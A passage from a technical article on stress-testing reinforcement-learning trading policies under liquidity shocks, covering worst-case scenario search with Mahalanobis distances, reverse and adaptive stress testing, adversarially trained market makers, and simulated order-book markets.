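The largest bid depth listed for one contract is $6.5 billion, more than twice the largest total for the whole exchange, so at least one of the two entries is probably wrong. Medians are therefore safer to use than means or maximums. Five-minute snapshots can miss a collapse as short as the one in 2010, so the lowest recorded depth may not be the true low. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* warns that each liquidation appears on both sides of the trade in Hyperliquid's trade records, so anyone using them to measure forced selling should count each liquidation once.

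The episodes also differ in how much warning preceded them. Depth in the E-mini had been declining for hours before the crash. In US Treasuries on 15 October 2014, the SEC and other agencies found that depth fell dramatically in the hour before a sudden price swing. In crypto in October 2025, the usual statistical warning sign, a rising correlation between successive price movements, did not appear beforehand. A policy that learns to retreat when depth declines might do well in shocks that build gradually and badly in sudden ones, so the scenario set should contain both.

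### Replay, single shifts and joint shifts

The simplest way to use an episode is to replay it. Replay keeps the real order of events and the real relationships between settings, including ones the tester did not think to model. But each episode provides only one path, and replaying March 2020 is a poor test of a policy trained on data from that month. Recorded data also cannot respond to the policy's orders, so replay is most useful for policies that trade too little to move the market much, and for checking that a simulator's invented shocks resemble a real one.

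The second approach changes one setting at a time and keeps the rest normal. With eight settings and two stressed values for each, this takes 16 runs plus one normal run. It shows which setting hurts the policy most, so the developer knows what to fix. If a seller loses little when the spread triples but a lot when recovery slows, it is probably sending its pieces too close together.

Shifting settings separately misses how they compound. In the million-share example, halving volume alone raises the impact by 0.26 percentage points, and doubling volatility alone raises it by 0.63. Adding both increases to the calm-market figure gives 1.53%, but changing both settings together gives 1.79%, which is $131,000 more. Single shifts can also create market conditions that rarely occur, such as six times the normal spread with no change in volatility.

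Shifting several settings together avoids this, but three values for each of eight settings make 6,561 combinations. A practical shortcut is to take a stress multiplier for each setting from one episode and scale them all with a single severity number $z$:

$$\theta_j(z)=\theta_j^{0}\,m_j^{\,z}$$

$\theta_j^0$ is the normal value of setting $j$, and $m_j$ is its multiplier. The market is normal at $z=0$ and matches the episode at $z=1$. For the 10-year Treasury note, the multipliers are 2 for the spread, 0.1 for depth and about 5.5 for impact. At $z=0.5$, the spread is 1.4 times normal, depth is 32% of normal and impact is 2.3 times normal. Raising $z$ in steps, including past 1, shows how severe a shock the policy can take before its losses become unacceptable.

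The multipliers should come from the same market. Combining the 30-year bond's spread with the 10-year note's depth would describe a security less liquid than either, even though both numbers are real. Even within one market, the extremes may fall on different days: the 30-year bond's spread peaked on 13 March, but its depth was lowest on 17 March. Applying the worst values together is therefore harsher than the actual episode, which is acceptable if the tester says so. Several profiles are better than one, because a policy that learns to stop trading when the spread widens would pass a test based on the 30-year bond but could still sell into an emptying order book like the E-mini's in 2010. Formal search methods can look for worse combinations, but they also need limits that keep the market realistic.

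### Common errors

The most common shortcut is to raise trading fees while still filling every order. In *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning*, Lucius, Koch and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to hedge exposure to the S&P 500 by trading an index fund. They report that it is robust to doubled transaction costs, and they also tried extra charges of 8 to 20 basis points per trade. Their simulator executes each trade in full. It has terms for market impact, but they set these to zero and left nonlinear impact to future stress tests. These assumptions may be close to accurate on most days for a small position in a very liquid fund. However, a test built on them does not show what happens when the policy can sell only part of its position, which would be the main risk for a market maker.

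Drawing each setting's shock independently makes days when all of them are stressed far too rare. Suppose spread, depth, recovery speed and impact each reach stressed levels on 5% of days. If the simulator draws them independently, all four coincide on about one day in 160,000, or once in 640 years of trading. If they are actually stressed on the same days, they coincide about once a month. A test with thousands of independently drawn scenarios can therefore contain no day that resembles March 2020.

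Test designers often build in instant recovery by accident. A replay simulator that loads the next recorded order book at every step restores whatever depth the policy has just used. The policy can then sell 500 shares a minute indefinitely, even though the book in the earlier example would have been nearly empty after the second order. To avoid this, the simulator has to track how much depth the policy has used and restore it at the measured recovery speed.

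Finally, a shock can end before the policy next trades. In the configuration that Lucius and colleagues selected, the policy trades only on every 25th trading day. The worst of the March 2020 Treasury disruption lasted 12 trading days, so a single run has only a 48% chance of placing any trade during a shock of that length. The five-minute crash of 2010 would almost certainly fall between two trades. The policy would then pass the test without having traded during the shock. The tester should start the same shock at many points in the trading schedule, report separately the runs in which the policy had to trade during the shock, and include some shocks that last longer than the interval between trades.

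## Searching for the worst plausible scenario

The severity number $z$ moves every setting along a path that the tester chose in advance. A search can also try combinations off that path, but it needs to be limited to a stated set of plausible scenarios. Without that limit, the worst case for any policy that holds a position is a market in which the price falls to zero and no buyer returns. Good and bad policies both lose everything in that market, so the result doesn't help anyone choose between them.

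### Distance from normal conditions

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, define the limit with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a combination of settings lies from normal:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ lists the stressed settings, $\mu$ lists their normal values, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each setting varies and how the settings move together. With one setting, $d$ is the number of standard deviations from normal. With several, a combination that follows the usual correlations gives a smaller $d$ than one that goes against them. If spreads normally widen when depth falls, a wide spread with a thin book is closer to normal than an equally wide spread with a deep book.

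The tester picks a maximum distance $k$ and looks for the largest loss $L$ within it:

$$\max_{x:\;d(x)\le k} L(x)$$

Breuer and colleagues compared this search with a hand-picked scenario, using a model of a bank that had lent the equivalent of €1 million in Swiss francs. The hand-picked scenario, in which the economy shrank by 3%, had a distance of 5.42. It reduced the bank's expected profit on the riskier group of borrowers from €16,001 to €15,950. The worst scenario at the same distance produced an expected loss of €98,101, more than the capital regulators required the bank to hold against the loans. The portfolio's main risk was the exchange rate, which the recession scenario barely changed. A tester who triples the spread for a policy that trades mostly with limit orders could similarly miss that policy's main risk.

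### The formula for a linear loss

If the loss is a weighted sum of the changes in the settings, there is no need to search. Finger (2005), in *What's the worst that could happen?*, gives the solution for a portfolio whose value depends linearly on market prices. Written for costs, with $c_j$ as the cost of a one-unit change in setting $j$, it is

$$L^{*}=k\sqrt{c^{\top}\Sigma c}\,,\qquad x^{*}=\mu+\frac{k\,\Sigma c}{\sqrt{c^{\top}\Sigma c}}$$

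An illustrative policy is exposed to two settings, the logarithm of the spread and the logarithm of depth loss. An increase of one unit makes the spread 2.72 times as wide, or reduces depth by the same factor. The settings have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4, respectively, and a correlation of 0.6. Each unit of the spread setting costs the policy 10 basis points, and each unit of the depth setting costs 20.

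The variances are 0.25 and 0.16, and the covariance is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the costs gives 0.25 × 10 + 0.12 × 20 = 4.9 for the spread and 0.12 × 10 + 0.16 × 20 = 4.4 for depth. The quantity under the square root is 10 × 4.9 + 20 × 4.4 = 137, and its root is 11.70. At distance 3, the worst loss is therefore 3 × 11.70 = 35.1 basis points. It occurs when the spread changes by 1.26 units and depth by 1.13, which puts spreads at 3.5 times their normal width and depth at 32% of normal.

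A scenario that widens the spread by three standard deviations, to 4.5 times normal, and leaves depth unchanged costs only 15 basis points. It is also less plausible, at a distance of 3.75, because depth would normally fall too. If depth drops to the level expected for that spread, 49% of normal, the distance shrinks to 3 and the cost rises to 29.4 basis points. Breuer and colleagues prove that, for elliptical distributions such as the normal, when a tester fixes only some of the variables, the most plausible scenario sets the rest to their expected values given the fixed ones.

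The worst scenario can contain changes that help. Finger's bond portfolio held less yen than its benchmark, so a fall in the yen improved its relative performance, yet the yen fell in its worst scenario. This can happen because the formula multiplies the costs by the covariances, so a setting can move because of the other settings it usually moves with.

The limit should be a distance rather than a probability. With two normally distributed settings, 98.9% of days lie within distance 3, but with eight, the region has to extend to distance 4.45 to contain the same share. If a tester keeps the probability at 98.9% and adds six settings that have no effect on the policy's costs, the worst loss rises from 35.1 to 52.1. Breuer and colleagues point out this flaw in earlier work and avoid it by fixing the distance. Finger fixes the probability, with more than 200 settings, so the number of settings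 he included affects the size of his worst loss, though not the direction of his worst scenario.

### Starting from the loss

Reverse stress testing starts with a loss the developer could not accept and looks for the most plausible scenario that causes it. In the linear example, a loss of 50 basis points first becomes possible at distance 50 / 11.70 = 4.27, where spreads are 6 times wider and depth is at 20% of normal.

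*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes the search geometrically. Equally plausible scenarios form an ellipse around normal conditions, and the unacceptable scenarios lie beyond a boundary. The most plausible unacceptable scenario is the point where the smallest ellipse that reaches the boundary touches it. According to *Empirical Implementation*, a paper on reverse stress tests, McNeil and Smith called a closely related point the "most likely ruin event" in 2012. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) treats plausibility, loss and scenario as three parts of one problem, so a tester can start from whichever is easiest to agree on.

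A single scenario gives a false sense of precision, so the 2026 paper also collects the unacceptable scenarios close to it. *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (Csiszár and Breuer, 2015) gives some support for this by proving that nearly-worst cases cluster around one worst case, so a search that stops slightly early still ends near it. However, the scenarios in that proof are probability distributions over market conditions. The result does not carry over to individual settings of those conditions, where a learned policy can have several unrelated weaknesses.

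### Why a learned policy breaks the shortcut

Under the linear formula, every extra unit of stress adds the same cost. But a learned policy changes its orders as conditions change, so its costs can jump, level off or fall.

Suppose the policy in the example has learned to stop trading when the spread reaches three times normal, and that waiting costs it nothing. In the formula's worst scenario, the spread is 3.5 times normal, so the policy does not trade, and a tester who ran only that scenario would report a loss of zero. In another scenario, also at distance 3, the spread is just under three times normal and depth is at 31%. The policy keeps trading there and loses 34.6 basis points. A tester who raised the severity in steps towards the formula's scenario would find a loss of about 30.7 basis points just before the policy stopped trading.

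The worst direction can also reverse as the limit widens. For the safer borrowers in Breuer and colleagues' study, the worst scenario within distance 4 was a rise in the exchange rate, which left the bank with an expected profit of €13,859. Within distance 6 it was a fall in the exchange rate, with an expected loss of €135,203. Scaling up the first scenario by half would have moved the exchange rate in the wrong direction, so the search has to start again at each new limit.

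For a learned policy, the tester can use black-box search, which needs only the loss from each run and no knowledge of how the policy works inside:

1. Draw several thousand scenarios from across the whole permitted region, and run the policy in each one with the same random seeds.
2. Keep the worst few dozen, including some from separate parts of the region, and draw new scenarios near them.
3. Repeat until the worst loss stops growing.
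4. Rerun the worst scenarios with new seeds, and report those results.

The last step corrects for luck. If 1,000 scenarios all have the same true loss and each estimate has a standard error of 2 basis points, the worst estimate will overstate the loss by about 6.5 basis points. The same selection effect makes the best of many backtests look too good. Even after the correction, the search gives only a lower bound on the worst loss.

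### Adaptive stress testing

Many liquidity shocks unfold over time, and their timing matters as much as their size. A path of 200 steps with three settings at each step has 600 numbers, too many for random sampling to cover. Adaptive stress testing instead trains a second reinforcement learning agent to choose the market's changes at each step. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used the method on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system and found several types of near-collision, which contributed to the system's certification.

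The tester first defines failure, for example a loss of 50 basis points or an inventory above its limit. As *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) sets out the problem, the aim is to find the most probable path that ends in failure. Taking logarithms turns the product of the step probabilities into a sum:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log p(a_t\mid s_t)\qquad\text{subject to } s_T\in E$$

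Here $a_t$ is the market change at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, and $E$ is the set of failures. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which the search agent picks a change, the simulator applies it, and the system under test acts. The simulator then returns the likelihood of the change and whether a failure has occurred, and the search agent's reward depends on both.

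Most early paths end without a failure, so the search agent also needs a signal that shows how close each path came to one. The standard reward, as *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains, penalizes a path without a failure by the distance by which it missed. If a trading policy fails at a loss of 50, a path that loses 42 receives a penalty of 8. The penalty has to be large compared with the likelihood term, or the agent will favor probable paths that don't lead to failure. The paper also uses a reward that depends on severity as well as likelihood. That would suit trading, where losses of 51 and 200 both count as failures but have very different consequences.

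The assumed probabilities strongly affect which failures the search finds. If successive changes are independent and normally distributed, a single jump of six standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by 18. Nine consecutive moves of two-thirds of a standard deviation add up to the same change but lower the log-likelihood by only 2. When both paths make the policy fail, the search will select the gradual one. Real markets also have sudden shocks, so the tester should include jumps in the probability model or run a separate search for abrupt failures.

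The search agent may also miss the most likely failure. In tests on self-driving cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning identified failures that were more probable than those from an older tree search, and did so more efficiently. A tester who had relied on the tree search would have underestimated how likely the failures were.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* also introduced a version that tests a system relative to a baseline, and used it to compare the prototype with the collision-avoidance system already in service. A trading version could look for likely paths on which the learned policy fails and TWAP does not.

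### Training against the worst model

A stress test keeps the policy fixed and varies the market. Robust reinforcement learning also changes the policy, looking for the one whose worst result is best:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^tR_t\right]$$

$\theta$ is one model of the market, and $\Theta$ is the scenario set, which this field calls the uncertainty set. The inner minimisation is the search for the worst case. If policy A earns 20 in a normal market and loses 10 in the worst one, while policy B earns 14 in the normal market and 5 in the worst, B scores higher under this objective, however rare the worst market is. Widening the set trades more profit in normal markets for protection.

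The simplest scenario set is a box, which gives each setting its own range and ignores correlations. In the two-setting example, ranges of three standard deviations would allow a spread 4.5 times normal and depth 3.3 times normal at once, a combination at distance 6.7. Other designs use ellipses or limits on the distance between probability distributions.

The designer also has to decide how often the adversary, a second learning agent that picks market conditions, can change them. An adversary that moves once per episode fixes the conditions at the start, while one that moves at every step can respond to what the policy has just done. The second kind can also keep the same conditions, so at its strongest it does at least as much damage as the strongest adversary of the first kind.

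An adversary that can change the price drift at every step can cause much larger losses than a constant drift. Suppose a market maker holds five units for the first half of an episode and is short five units for the second half. If the price rises at a constant rate of 5 per episode, the market maker gains 12.5 in the first half and loses 12.5 in the second. The adversary can instead make the price fall and then rise at the same rate, so that the market maker loses 12.5 in each half, or 25 in total.

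An adversary that moves at every step is a reasonable model of other traders who can detect the policy's position and trade against it. For a shock that affects the whole market for days, such as the one in March 2020, an adversary that chooses once for the whole episode is more realistic, because the Treasury market did not reverse direction whenever one dealer's inventory changed sign. A designer could also compromise by limiting how much the adversary can change its choice at each step.

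### The first adversarial market maker

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to train a market maker this way, as far as they knew. They used a model that Avellaneda and Stoikov published in 2008. In its discrete form, the mid price $Z$ changes at each step by a drift and a random shock:

$$Z_{n+1}=Z_n+b\,\Delta t+\sigma W_n$$

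$b$ is the drift, $\sigma$ is the volatility, and $W_n$ is a normally distributed shock with variance $\Delta t$. The market maker offers to buy one unit at a distance $\delta^+$ below the mid price and to sell one unit at a distance $\delta^-$ above it. Its orders fill at random, at the rates

$$\lambda^{\pm}=A\,e^{-k\delta^{\pm}}$$

In this formula, $A$ is the rate at which market orders arrive, and $k$ determines how quickly fills become rarer as the quote moves away from the mid price. A more distant quote earns more on each trade but trades less often. With the normal values, $A=140$ and $k=1.5$, the best fixed distance is $1/k$, or about 0.67. Over an episode of length 1, each side then trades about 51 times, and the total expected profit is about 69.

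Spooner and Savani chose the model over recorded order books because it is simple enough to analyse. But it has no queue or partial fills, and trades do not move the price.

Spooner and Savani trained market makers in the normal market, in markets drawn at random, and against an adversary. At each of 200 steps, the adversary could observe the market maker's inventory, set the drift anywhere from −5 to 5, and vary the arrival rate and $k$ by up to 25% either way. The table shows how some of the trained market makers did in the normal market. The Sharpe ratio here is average final wealth divided by its standard deviation.

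| Training | Average final wealth | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 |
| Random markets | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 |
| Adversary controls arrival rate only | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 |
| Adversary controls $k$ only | 66.9 | 12.7 | 5.27 |
| Adversary controls drift only | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 |
| Normal market, with inventory penalty | 63.4 | 6.8 | 9.36 |

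Training against the full adversary reduced average wealth by 3% and the standard deviation by 44%. Nearly all of the benefit came from the adversary's control of the price drift. The drift adversary moves the price against whatever position the market maker holds, so the market maker learns to hold less. An adversary that controlled only one of the two liquidity settings did not help. Its best choice is always to make trades rarer, which reduces profit whatever the market maker does and gives the market maker little reason to avoid large positions. This suggests that a policy may learn very little from liquidity shocks that only reduce fills, so the scenario also needs something that makes holding inventory dangerous.

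The last row weakens the case for an adversary, because a penalty on inventory is much simpler to add and gives almost the same Sharpe ratio in the normal market. Spooner and Savani report that adversarial training also did better in random and adversarial markets, but their table covers only the normal market. They used the same ranges for the adversary in testing as in training.

They also checked whether the adversary had been strong enough by freezing each agent in turn and training a new opponent against it. Neither side found a better strategy. This check matters because a market maker can learn to beat one adversary and remain vulnerable to others. In *Robust Market Making*, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023) trained the adversary first and then stored it in the simulator while the market maker learned. A market maker trained this way should be tested against a newly trained adversary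 before anyone treats its result as a worst case.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the main findings with new code. They also added the option not to quote, which improved returns, Sharpe ratios or both. This option matters in a liquidity shock, but exchange rules may restrict it. For example, the London Stock Exchange requires registered market makers to quote for at least 90% of the mandatory period.

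### Six parameters and nineteen tests

*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (Yang and Xu, 2026) adds two features of real markets to the model. Orders follow a Hawkes process, in which each trade temporarily raises the rate of further trades, so they arrive in bursts. Trades also move the mid price against the market maker, so the price falls after it buys a unit. The adversary controls six parameters.

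| Parameter | Meaning | Normal value | Training range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| $b$ | Price drift | 0 | −5 to 5 |
| $A$ | Baseline rate of order arrivals | 140 | 105 to 175 |
| $k$ | How fast fills become rarer with distance from the mid price | 1.5 | 1.125 to 1.875 |
| $\kappa_H$ | How fast a burst of orders fades | 60 | 35 to 60 |
| $\gamma_H$ | How much one trade raises the arrival rate | 0 | 0 to 40 |
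| $\xi$ | Price impact of one traded unit | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Yang and Xu compared four training methods in 19 test markets. The first used only the normal market, and the second drew all six parameters at random. The third, which they call ARLMM, was based on Spooner and Savani's three-parameter adversary. Their own method used a six-parameter adversary and added an LSTM, a neural network with memory, to process the last 40 observations. Both adversaries moved once per episode, whereas Spooner and Savani's original moved at every step, so ARLMM is probably weaker than the original.

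In the extreme upward test, the drift is 5, the baseline arrival rate is at its lowest, and $k$, $\gamma_H$ and $\xi$ are at their highest.

| Training method | Average wealth, normal market | Average wealth, extreme upward | Average of worst 10%, extreme upward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal market | 15.0 | 5.1 | −4.9 |
| Random markets | 20.9 | 9.2 | −1.4 |
| Three-parameter adversary (ARLMM) | 19.8 | 13.2 | 4.5 |
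| Six-parameter adversary and LSTM | 27.0 | 20.1 | 10.7 |

On the worst-10% measure, Yang and Xu's method beat ARLMM in all 19 tests and random training in 18, while ARLMM beat random training in only nine. These results are consistent, but they don't establish that the new adversary makes a policy robust to shocks.

All 19 tests, including the markets labelled "ultra", use values that the six-parameter adversary could choose during training, so they test familiar kinds of stress. The training ranges are also narrow compared with real shocks. The baseline arrival rate never falls by more than 25%, while depth in the 10-year Treasury note fell by 90% in March 2020. Volatility stays constant throughout.

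The experiment also changes the adversary and the network together. Yang and Xu credit much of the improvement to the LSTM's memory, but either change could account for most of it, because they report no run with the six-parameter adversary and the old network, and none with the LSTM and random markets.

The normal-market results suggest that all four policies are poorly trained and that their scores reflect something besides robustness. The policy trained only in the normal market should be hard to beat there, since it had nothing else to learn, but it earned 15.0 while the policy trained against the six-parameter adversary earned 27.0. With bursts and impact switched off, this is the same market in which Spooner and Savani's policies earned about 65. Quoting at the fixed distance of 0.67 would earn between about 60 and 69, depending on whether several orders can fill in one step.

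The training budget may be the reason. Yang and Xu trained for 800,000 steps, with 200 steps in each run and 50 runs in each episode. That makes 80 episodes, so an adversary that moves once per episode made only 80 choices. Spooner and Savani trained for a million episodes.

Some of the gap in the extreme test also comes from a simple bias. The policy trained in the normal market ended its runs short by an average of 1.4 units, so it lost money whenever the price drifted up. The policy trained with the six-parameter adversary was short by only 0.2. In two other tests that differ only in drift, raising the drift from 0 to 5 reduced average wealth by 6.0 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second, which explains about a third of the gap. The bias may also explain the one test in which random training won, where the price drifted down and being short was profitable. A developer could find such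 a bias with a much simpler test.

### Who sets the limit

Developers have a reason to prefer a small limit and can defend it with data from a calm year. A reviewer who wants to block a policy can choose a limit so large that nothing passes. *Notes on Correlation Stress Tests* (2025) describes choosing a plausibility limit as close to stating a tolerance for risk. On that view, the people who would bear the loss should choose the limit before anyone has seen the results.

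Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, proposes starting with a large loss and using the tails of the baseline model to find the combinations of conditions most likely to have caused it. Scenarios near those combinations count as plausible. This avoids setting an arbitrary outside limit on distance, but someone still has to choose the size of the loss and the baseline model.

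Reverse testing makes the disagreement easier to discuss. The developer reports that a loss of 50 first becomes possible at distance 4.27, and the reviewer can ask whether real shocks have gone that far. With the example's standard deviations and correlation, the March 2020 figures for the 30-year Treasury bond (spread 6 times normal, depth 38%) lie at distance 3.6, and those for the 10-year note (spread twice normal, depth 10%) lie at 6.3. A limit of 3 would exclude both of these real shocks. The standard deviations are invented, but a tester can do the same calculation with real ones and should widen the limit if it excludes a relevant historical shock.

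### Fat tails and changing correlations

If the two settings were normally distributed, a day at distance 6.3 or beyond would occur about once in 440 million days. Under a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same covariance matrix, it would occur about once in 440 days. The t distribution has fat tails, so extreme values are much more common. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* notes that the Mahalanobis distance suits both distributions, so the ranking of scenarios stays the same. Converting a distance into a frequency is much less reliable than ranking by distance, and testers should avoid it unless they have good data on the tails.

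Deo warns that a model can match each setting's distribution and all the correlations and still generate the wrong kind of extreme scenarios. He instead stretches real observations, multiplying the largest value in each by a chosen factor and the others by smaller ones. With a factor of 2, values of 3 and 1 become 6 and 1.41. This method worked in two simulated financial networks, even when other generators produced no extreme scenarios. However, Deo's theory assumes fairly light tails, and he did not test the method on order books.

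Correlations can also change during a crisis. In the linear example, raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the worst loss at distance 3 only slightly, from 35.1 to 38.1, while doubling both standard deviations increases it from 35.1 to 70.2. The correlation matters much more for a policy that relies on hedging. If a policy holds one asset and is short an equal amount of another with the same volatility, a fall in their correlation from 0.9 to 0.5 multiplies the worst loss by 2.2. In 2012, JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, partly because positions meant to offset each other stopped moving together. In response to this case, Packham and Woebbeking (2018), in *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress testing*, developed a method that searches for harmful correlations within a limited distance of the normal ones.

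Finger's simpler remedy is to repeat the calculation with a covariance matrix from another period. Summer and Breuer (2019), in *Systematic and Systemic Stress Tests*, go further and treat the whole probability distribution as the scenario. They limit how far it can depart from the original distribution, measured by relative entropy, and look for the distribution with the worst expected result. In the linear example with normal distributions, a limit of 4.5 gives an average cost of 35.1, the same as the single worst scenario at distance 3, but the cost is higher than this on half of the days.

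Relative entropy is infinite for any scenario containing events that the reference distribution rules out, so no finite limit on it will admit such a scenario. If the historical data contain no trading halts and the reference distribution gives them zero probability, a liquidity stress test will exclude halts until the tester adds them to the reference distribution.

### Comparing policies fairly

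A search finds the weaknesses of the policy it runs on. If a developer searches for an old policy's worst case and then runs a new policy in the same scenario, the new policy has an unfair advantage because nobody has looked for its weaknesses. The earlier example shows how large this advantage can be, and the table gives the losses in basis points.

| Policy | Spread 3.5 times normal, depth 32% | Spread just under 3 times normal, depth 31% |
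|---|---:|---:|
| Always trades | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| Stops when the spread reaches 3 times normal | 0 | 34.6 |

In the first scenario, which is the worst for the policy that always trades, the policy with the stopping rule seems better by 35.1 basis points. When each policy faces its own worst case, the difference is 0.5 basis points. The stopping rule helps in many scenarios but hardly improves the worst case.

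A fair comparison needs a separate search for each policy, with the same limit and the same number of runs, because a longer search tends to find a larger loss. The tester can then run every policy in all the scenarios that the searches found. It also helps to include scenarios chosen without reference to any policy. *Systematic Scenario Selection*, by Flood and Korenko, provides a method that spreads a small number of scenarios evenly over the region to reduce blind spots. A policy that does well on that common set but badly in its own search has a specific weakness that the developer can try to fix. The fixed policy then needs a new search.

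## Choosing a simulated market that reacts to the policy

A search for the worst scenario can only find a policy's weaknesses under conditions that the simulated market can produce. If the simulated market makers never withdraw their orders, the search cannot find weaknesses that appear only when they do. The market model therefore matters as much as the scenario set.

Testers mainly use four kinds of simulated market. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the computing times below for parametric and generative models in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*. Each time is for one run of about 40,000 order messages, roughly what the market in AMD shares produces while a trader places 100 small orders.

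| Test market | What reacts to the policy's orders | Data needed | Computing | Shocks it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with an impact formula | Prices only, by a fixed formula | Recorded order books and an impact estimate | Almost none | Recorded episodes |
| Parametric model | Order rates, if they depend on the state of the book | About a month of order data for the stock | About 4 seconds on an ordinary processor | Any change in the model's parameters |
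| Population of trading agents | Each agent, by its own rule or learned policy | Little to run it, but calibration is difficult | Varies widely, up to 20 hours a run when the agents learn | Herding, withdrawal and forced selling, if someone programs them |
| Generative model | Potentially every later order | Years of order data from several stocks | 39 seconds to 12 minutes on a data-center graphics processor | Conditions similar to its training data |

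### Replay with an impact formula

Duflot and Robineau's bitcoin simulator is of this kind. Nigmatulin and colleagues tried three impact formulas. In the simplest, a trade that uses up the best price level shifts all later recorded prices permanently. In the second, called a propagator, each push to the price starts at one tick (the smallest price step) and fades with the lag $\ell$:

$$\text{push}(\ell)=\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3\sqrt{\ell}}$$

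The push is one tick at a lag of 1 and 0.70 of a tick at a lag of 100, and it never falls below two-thirds of a tick. In the third formula, the push fades exponentially.

The choice of impact formula can change which policy does best. Pausing between orders helps a seller if impact fades, but only delays the sale if impact is permanent. A tester who doesn't know how quickly impact fades in the policy's market should test the policy with both kinds of impact.

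A bigger problem is that the formula doesn't respond to the policy. Cheridito, Dupret and Wu (2025), in *ABIDES-MARL*, calculated the cheapest schedule for buying 1,000 shares in 20 steps, assuming a fixed path of impact coefficients. They then ran the schedule against market makers that had learned to set their own prices. When the other agents followed linear rules, the schedule cost more than TWAP in all twelve configurations. The simulated market opened 30% above or below the asset's true value, so we can infer little about real markets from the size of the difference. Still, a policy tuned to a fixed formula can do worse than an untuned one once market makers adapt.

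### Parametric models

Spooner and Savani's market-making model, with its formula for fill rates, is a very small parametric model. Larger ones generate a whole order book by randomly drawing new orders, cancellations and trades at rates estimated from data. How such a market reacts to the policy depends on which variables determine those rates.

In the classic version, the rates depend only on distance from the mid price, not on earlier orders. Nigmatulin and colleagues injected series of 100 orders into this market and found no measurable relationship between order size and price. A Hawkes model, in which orders arrive in bursts, did no better on AMD. In a queue-reactive model, the rates also depend on how many orders are waiting in the book. Prices in this model did respond to order size, but the constant in its impact law was only 0.09, compared with about 0.5 in real markets. A large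 seller would therefore look much safer in this market than it really is.

The main advantage of a parametric model is control. Suppose 100 limit orders arrive each minute and each stays for an average of one minute, so about 100 are waiting at any time. Halving the arrival rate and doubling the cancellation rate reduces this to about 25 orders, ignoring those that trade. The tester can set any depth this way and then add the impact that the model lacks.

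Speed matters too, because a black-box search may need thousands of runs. On one processor, 5,000 runs take under six hours at 4 seconds each, three days at 53 seconds (the time for one of the generative models), and six weeks at 12 minutes.

### Markets populated by trading agents

In ABIDES (Agent-Based Interactive Discrete Event Simulation), every trader is a separate program. A central kernel carries messages between the traders and a simulated exchange, with delays that the tester can set to the nanosecond. This makes ABIDES well suited to testing what happens when a policy's market data or orders arrive late.

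Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023), in *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, give a typical population:

- 50 value agents, which buy when the price is below an estimate of the asset's true value and sell when it is above
- 500 noise agents, which trade in random directions at random times
- 8 momentum agents, which follow recent price trends using limit orders
- 5 herding agents, which follow trends using market orders
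- 1 market maker

The five herding agents were enough to create price bubbles, and Zhu and colleagues also ran markets without them for comparison. To burst the bubbles, they stopped the herding agents from trading after 12,000 seconds, and the value agents then pushed the price back. A tester can create a liquidity shock in much the same way, for example by withdrawing the market maker or adding a trader that has to sell.

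The simulator generates the true value in advance, and Zhu and colleagues made it return to its average over time. A policy trained in this market could learn to buy after every price fall, because the value agents will eventually push the price back up. To represent a lasting fall, the tester has to lower the true value as well.

Rule-based agents also never change their rules, no matter how the policy behaves. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation*, instead built a market entirely from learning agents, each with its own reward and policy. They ran ten simulations, each of which took 20 hours, half of it for training before the market opened.

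An earlier extension, ABIDES-Gym, lets one reinforcement learning agent trade in ABIDES, while ABIDES-MARL allows several. With several agents, one that acts second could observe a price that already reflects the first agent's order. To prevent this, ABIDES-MARL pauses the market at each step and collects every agent's observations before any of them acts.

The results can depend heavily on which agents are in the market. Cheridito and colleagues removed the informed trader, who knows the asset's true value, leaving only a buyer and the market makers. The market makers learned that the buyer had to buy and quickly raised their prices, so the buyer could do little to reduce its costs. Testers who report a loss from such a market should also report how the loss changes with the mix of agents.

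*An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* (Zhang and Yu, AAAI 2026) describes a market simulator built from ten agents trained by imitation. Zhang and Yu split the 2019–2024 price history of QQQ, a Nasdaq-100 fund, into rising, falling and sideways periods, and trained the agents to copy the trades that someone with perfect foresight would have made in those periods. Another neural network combines the agents' actions into the next price, and the trading policy learns in the resulting market.

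Zhang and Yu claim that this makes the policy significantly more robust, based on averages over 12 backtests.

| Strategy | Average return | Average maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Policy trained in the simulator | 1.98% | 4.97% | 0.00077 |
| Buy and hold | 0.96% | 9.11% | −0.00063 |
| Reinforcement learning baseline | 0.97% | 9.11% | −0.00063 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.64% | 2.98% | 0.00438 |

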